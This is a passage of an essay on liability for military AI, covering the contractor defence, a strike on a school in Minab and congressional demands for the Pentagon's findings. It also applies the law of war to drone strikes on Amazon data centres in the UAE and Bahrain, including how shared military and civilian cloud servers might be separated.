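The first condition causes the most trouble. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the majority opinion, gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. If their hatches happen to open outward, the government has no particular interest in that feature, so the defence should not apply. Claude resembles the stock helicopter, since even Claude Gov was Anthropic's own initiative. A court might treat the Pentagon's testing of each version as approval of the design, but only if it found that officials had considered the feature that failed, and not merely accepted a product that worked well overall.

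A clause on "minimal refusal rates", like the disputed one in OpenAI's contract, would hardly count as a precise specification, and it would not cover a false summary.

Anthropic would do best on the third condition, because it warned the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. A provider that kept quiet about such a weakness to avoid a similar dispute could lose the defence.

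Palantir is better placed to use the defence because it has developed Maven with the Pentagon for years. If officials approved a screen that left out the date of each target entry, the omission would be the government's choice, and the defence could protect Palantir. It probably would not if Palantir had left the date out without anyone in government considering it.

A court that followed *Koohi v. United States* (1992) would dismiss a suit by the families in Minab against a contractor without reaching the *Boyle* conditions. In *Koohi*, relatives of passengers on the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system, alleging defects in it. A federal appeals court dismissed the case, reasoning that in combat the military owes no duty of care to the people it attacks, even by mistake, and that letting them sue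 the manufacturers would create such a duty indirectly. American courts have since disagreed about how far this protection extends to contractors. The *Boyle* conditions would matter more in a case like Boyle's own, for example if a pilot died in training because a model had misread a maintenance notice.

### The case for holding only the user responsible

*Palantir says militaries own AI targeting calls* reports that Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir in Britain, holds militaries, not the supplier, responsible for how the system is used. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his argument is serious. The military chooses the target, owns the database, sets the deadline and gives the order. Anthropic did none of these things at Minab and could not see anyone else do them. If officers could pass some of the blame to a supplier, they would have less reason to check its product.

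Shared liability could also lead to the arrangement that the Pentagon fought Anthropic to avoid, because a provider that might have to pay for a bad strike would want to know about strikes in advance, and perhaps to stop some of them.

I would accept most of this for decisions about a particular target, but it works less well for defects that only the supplier can find. If a provider's tests showed that its model often drops the date when it summarises a file, and the provider didn't disclose this, a careful officer might have no way of knowing. The company should be responsible for hiding a known defect, even if it has no say in operations. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, puts part of the blame on militaries, which he said rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get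 them".

Holding only the user responsible also assumes that the user will explain what it did. The Pentagon insisted on being allowed every lawful use and rejected its suppliers' limits, which strengthened the case that it must answer for the results, but so far it has not done so in public.

### What Congress has asked for

In March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how much the military was using AI in its strikes on Iran, and whether it planned to investigate the Minab strike as a war crime. In a letter of 6 July, Warren asked which AI tools the department uses at any stage of target selection, how it uses them, and whether it deploys AI anywhere in the military without human oversight. She gave the department two weeks to reply.

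A week later, more than two dozen senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the Pentagon's findings on the school strike, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. They asked for an unclassified version, which they saw "no justification" for withholding, and a plan to prevent a repeat. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing.

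The Minab school report had been nearly finished for some time. Investigators had submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and an official quoted by KEYT attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed more study. That may explain a few months of the delay. But according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released it.

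The department can ignore these letters because they have no legal force. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, but Republicans have controlled the committees throughout the war. They lost seats in November. Any committee that passes to the Democrats in January could demand the report and Maven's records for the Minab target, including any questions officers asked Claude.

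## Data centres in the Gulf: when shared hardware becomes a target

Military AI runs on servers, and an enemy can bomb the building that houses them. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, a drone strike set fire to an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates. By the next morning, two more Amazon sites in the Gulf had failed. Nobody has shown publicly that any army was using these buildings. But Amazon sells cloud services to the American and Israeli militaries as well as to banks, and Iran said the data centres were supporting its enemies.

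### What Amazon and its customers lost

Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres, so that a fire in one zone leaves the others running. The UAE region had three. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, first reported in its public log that "objects" had struck a data centre there at about 4.30 pm local time (AWS, 2026). The fire brigade cut the power while fighting the fire. The next morning, AWS logged faults in a second UAE zone and in Bahrain within about three minutes of each other. It later confirmed that drones had hit two of its UAE facilities directly and that another had landed close to one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the firefighting caused further damage.

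Amazon's main storage service can survive the loss of one zone in a region. It worked normally after the first strike but began failing for many customers when the second zone went down.

The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) names four large banks whose digital services were temporarily interrupted. The ride-hailing service Careem and the payment apps Alaan and Hubpay also reported outages, according to EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs*. In April a second Bahrain zone failed, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere or restored it from backups.

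Iran gave more than one reason for attacking. Its Fars news agency wrote that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers in supporting the enemy's military", as quoted in Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). The Revolutionary Guards later claimed another strike on an Amazon centre in Bahrain and called it retaliation for assassinations, according to Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests wider aims, such as harming America's Gulf allies and using up their air-defence missiles.

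### When a building becomes a military objective

Under the law of war, every object is either civilian or a military objective, and only military objectives may be attacked. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I sets a two-part test for military objectives. The object must make "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

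Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the protocol, but many of its rules still bind them as custom because states generally follow those rules and accept them as law. The table draws mainly on Just Security's legal analysis *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*.

| Rule in the protocol | What it requires | States outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 52(2) | Attack only objects that meet both parts of the test | Custom binds them, and the Pentagon's manual uses the same definition |
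| Article 52(3) | In case of doubt, treat the object as civilian | Most lawyers think so, and the Pentagon's manual has a similar presumption |
| Articles 51 and 57 | Cause no excessive civilian harm, and take feasible precautions to reduce it | Custom binds them, but they disagree about how to count the civilian parts of a military target |
| Article 58 | Protect civilians under one's own control from the effects of attacks, as far as feasible | Custom binds them to the general duty |

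None of Iran's stated reasons passes the test. An attacker has to establish what a building is used for before striking it, so Iran could not lawfully bomb a data centre to find that out. Retaliation and economic pressure are not military advantages under article 52(2) either.

A data centre that was hit was a legitimate target only if it was itself doing military work, so Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon don't settle the question. Just Security doubts that the sites held American secrets, because the Pentagon requires cloud contractors to keep its data in the United States or on Pentagon premises unless an official authorises an exception. It is more plausible that the sites ran AI models for the military, since a nearby data centre can return answers faster, but there is no public evidence of that either.

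Lawyers and analysts disagree about how much to conclude from this. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the strikes likely war crimes. The arms-control researcher Vincent Boulanin told Euronews, in *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (2026), that the sites were very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. Just Security considers the public information too thin for a definite verdict. That caution is right about how the servers were being used. But if Fars described the motive accurately, Iran did not know how they were being used, and the rule on doubt counts heavily against it.

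The same rules apply to Iran's enemies. According to SMEX, a digital rights group, civil society groups have reported that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centres in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards. That link would not by itself make the data centre a lawful target, because its servers would still have to contribute to military action.

### A data centre with a 5 per cent military load

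Suppose a data centre has 10,000 servers and an army uses 500 of them. The law sets no minimum share of military use, so this 5 per cent could make the whole building a lawful target or have no effect on its legal status.

If the 500 servers hold only personnel records for park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers (an example adapted from Just Security), they make no effective contribution to military action, and the building remains civilian. If they run a program that finds missile launchers in live drone video, they clearly do contribute, and disabling them would give the enemy a definite advantage.

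The army may have two more copies of the program at other sites, ready to take over within a minute. According to *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), backups do not affect whether a strike offers a definite advantage. An analysis in Just Security also treats the building as a military objective, but counts the backups under the proportionality rule, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Destroying one of three copies gains the attacker little, so the rule would forbid the strike at a much lower level of expected civilian harm.

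What counts as civilian harm is disputed. The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as a single military objective, so the loss of the other 9,500 servers would not count as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of war, holds that an attacker must also weigh damage to the civilian parts. That would include every server the attacker could identify as purely civilian.

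On both views, the attacker has to consider foreseeable indirect harm to people. If the civilian servers run food-delivery apps, the attacker can ignore the customers' annoyance. Even a bank outage wouldn't count unless it led to physical harm, such as severe hunger. But if the servers dispatch a city's ambulances, the attacker might expect 20 deaths from delays. There is no formula for weighing those deaths against the military gain. A commander might defend them if the strike would stop the enemy's only working targeting program, but could hardly do so if the program would be running again a minute later.

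An attacker may not know that ambulance services rely on a data centre, because operators rarely reveal what their data centres host. This secrecy protects hospital records from thieves, but it can also prevent an attacker from foreseeing how many patients depend on the building.

If the 500 military servers fill one hall with its own power and cooling, the ICRC's approach would require the attacker to hit only that hall where feasible, or to disable the servers with a cyberattack. The American position may also allow for this, since it applies most clearly when an attacker cannot strike only part of an object. But cloud software often spreads a customer's work across many machines, and the attacker has no such choice if the army's program runs in all ten halls. Even a precise hit on one hall could shut down the other nine. At the first UAE site, the fire brigade cut the power to the whole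 facility.

### The duty to keep them apart

Article 58 requires a defending state, as far as feasible, to try to move civilians and civilian objects under its control away from military objectives, to avoid putting military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and to take other necessary precautions. The attacker must still meet its own duties even if the defender ignores these.

The duty is easier to apply to a barracks than to a shared data centre. If an American command ran a model in a Dubai data centre, the United States would choose where the model ran, but the bank customers sharing the building would be under the UAE's control. UNIDIR leaves open whether feasible precautions require strict physical separation, and asks governments and companies to clarify who should do what.

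The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) asks states to consider "physically or technically separating" military from civilian infrastructure, services and products, to the extent feasible. The ICRC has given companies similar advice, and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that it also urged them to "prevent or minimize" military use of their civilian services and to warn employees of the risks. These are recommendations, but article 58 supports them wherever separation is feasible.

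Technical separation through software can keep a bank's staff out of the army's files, and it may let an enemy disable the army's accounts without touching the bank's. But without physical separation, a drone strike on the army's servers could destroy the bank's too. Even a locked enclave for Secret data may share a building and a power supply with civilian machines. The Pentagon designed its Impact Levels to protect military data from other customers, not to protect those customers from attacks on the military.

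Just Security describes several ways to comply. A state can stay out of civilian data centres, as South Korea did when it built its Defense Integrated Data Center. North Korean hackers later attacked it without affecting civilian data or services. A military can also rent separate facilities from a commercial provider. Amazon makes self-contained modular data centres for the Pentagon, for use where there is little infrastructure. If an army has to share, it can at least avoid buildings that hold health or banking data. This option protects civilians least but should be the cheapest, since a provider usually knows which of its customers are hospitals and banks.

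### The price of a military cloud

A separate military cloud helps protect civilians, because an attack on it need not destroy a bank's records. An army can also put its servers on a defended base. Commercial data centres are hard to hide and, according to UNIDIR, not designed to withstand military attack. The Tom's Hardware article *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering putting data centres underground. This would make them harder to hit but would not separate military users from civilian ones.

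Putting military systems in a separate building makes them easier to target, because an enemy that identifies the building knows it is military and has fewer civilians to consider. The army loses some protection, but the law does not entitle it to protection gained by mixing with civilians. An army that deliberately used bank customers to discourage an attack would be using them as human shields, which the law forbids.

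Cost is a better objection to giving an army its own data centres. To keep working after losing one of n equal sites, an army needs n/(n − 1) times the computing power it normally uses. That is 1.5 times with three sites and about 1.1 times with ten. The Gulf strikes disabled two of the three UAE zones in less than a day. Preparing to lose two sites requires n/(n − 2) times the normal computing power, which is 3 times with three sites and 1.25 times with ten. A large commercial cloud can spread the cost of many sites over all its customers, whereas a small country's army would have to pay for the idle machines itself.

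Israel argues that commercial clouds give it advanced chips and storage that state-owned data centres could not provide. UNIDIR also describes commercial providers as the only organisations now able to manage the amount of computing involved. The United States has more choice because it can pay Amazon to build separate facilities. More should count as "feasible" for a rich military than for a poor one.

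Spreading work across sites also gives less protection in war than in peacetime. Amazon planned its zones to cope with accidents in one place, but an enemy can strike several zones at once. The customers who recovered best had copies in other regions. An army could also keep copies in other regions, but that might make a data centre in a neutral country a target. UNIDIR warns that such strikes could spread a war well beyond the states fighting it.

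A sensible compromise would separate computing by what it does. Records that don't contribute to military action could stay in the commercial cloud, while anything that supports live operations, such as target analysis or the processing of intercepted calls, would go to separate buildings. This would need far fewer dedicated servers than moving every military customer there. But a general model that does both kinds of work is hard to classify.

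### Lawyers who doubt that a cloud can be divided

Some lawyers question whether the law can treat a shared data centre as separate military and civilian parts. A study group of the International Law Association, cited by Just Security, found that under the prevailing understanding, the entire object becomes a lawful target once its use meets the definition of a military objective. The servers are networked and probably fixed to the building, and fire spreads between them. On this reasoning, labelling a server "hospital" does not change whether the building is a lawful target, though an attacker must still consider the patients.

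The ICRC's position protects civilians better, but it depends on the attacker being able to tell civilian servers from military ones. In a cloud, a machine that processes card payments may run a military program five minutes later. Physical separation would solve this problem for both schools of thought, because a hospital's servers would no longer be in the building under attack.

Lawyers also disagree about whether data is an "object". If it isn't, deleting a bank's records does not in itself count as damage to a civilian object, even if nobody can restore them. The experience of Amazon's customers in Bahrain shows that data can be lost permanently. Treating data as an object would protect civilian data, but it could also make a military file a lawful target in its own right. UNIDIR asks whether an attacker could then destroy part of the data centre to reach the file.

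Separation also has to be credible to the enemy. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, notes that companies face these risks even if an enemy wrongly links them to military operations. Iran attacked without showing that any army used the buildings, so moving military work elsewhere would have protected them only if Iran had known about the move and believed it. Amazon could have an outside inspector certify that certain sites do no military work, but an enemy would then know to target the uncertified sites.
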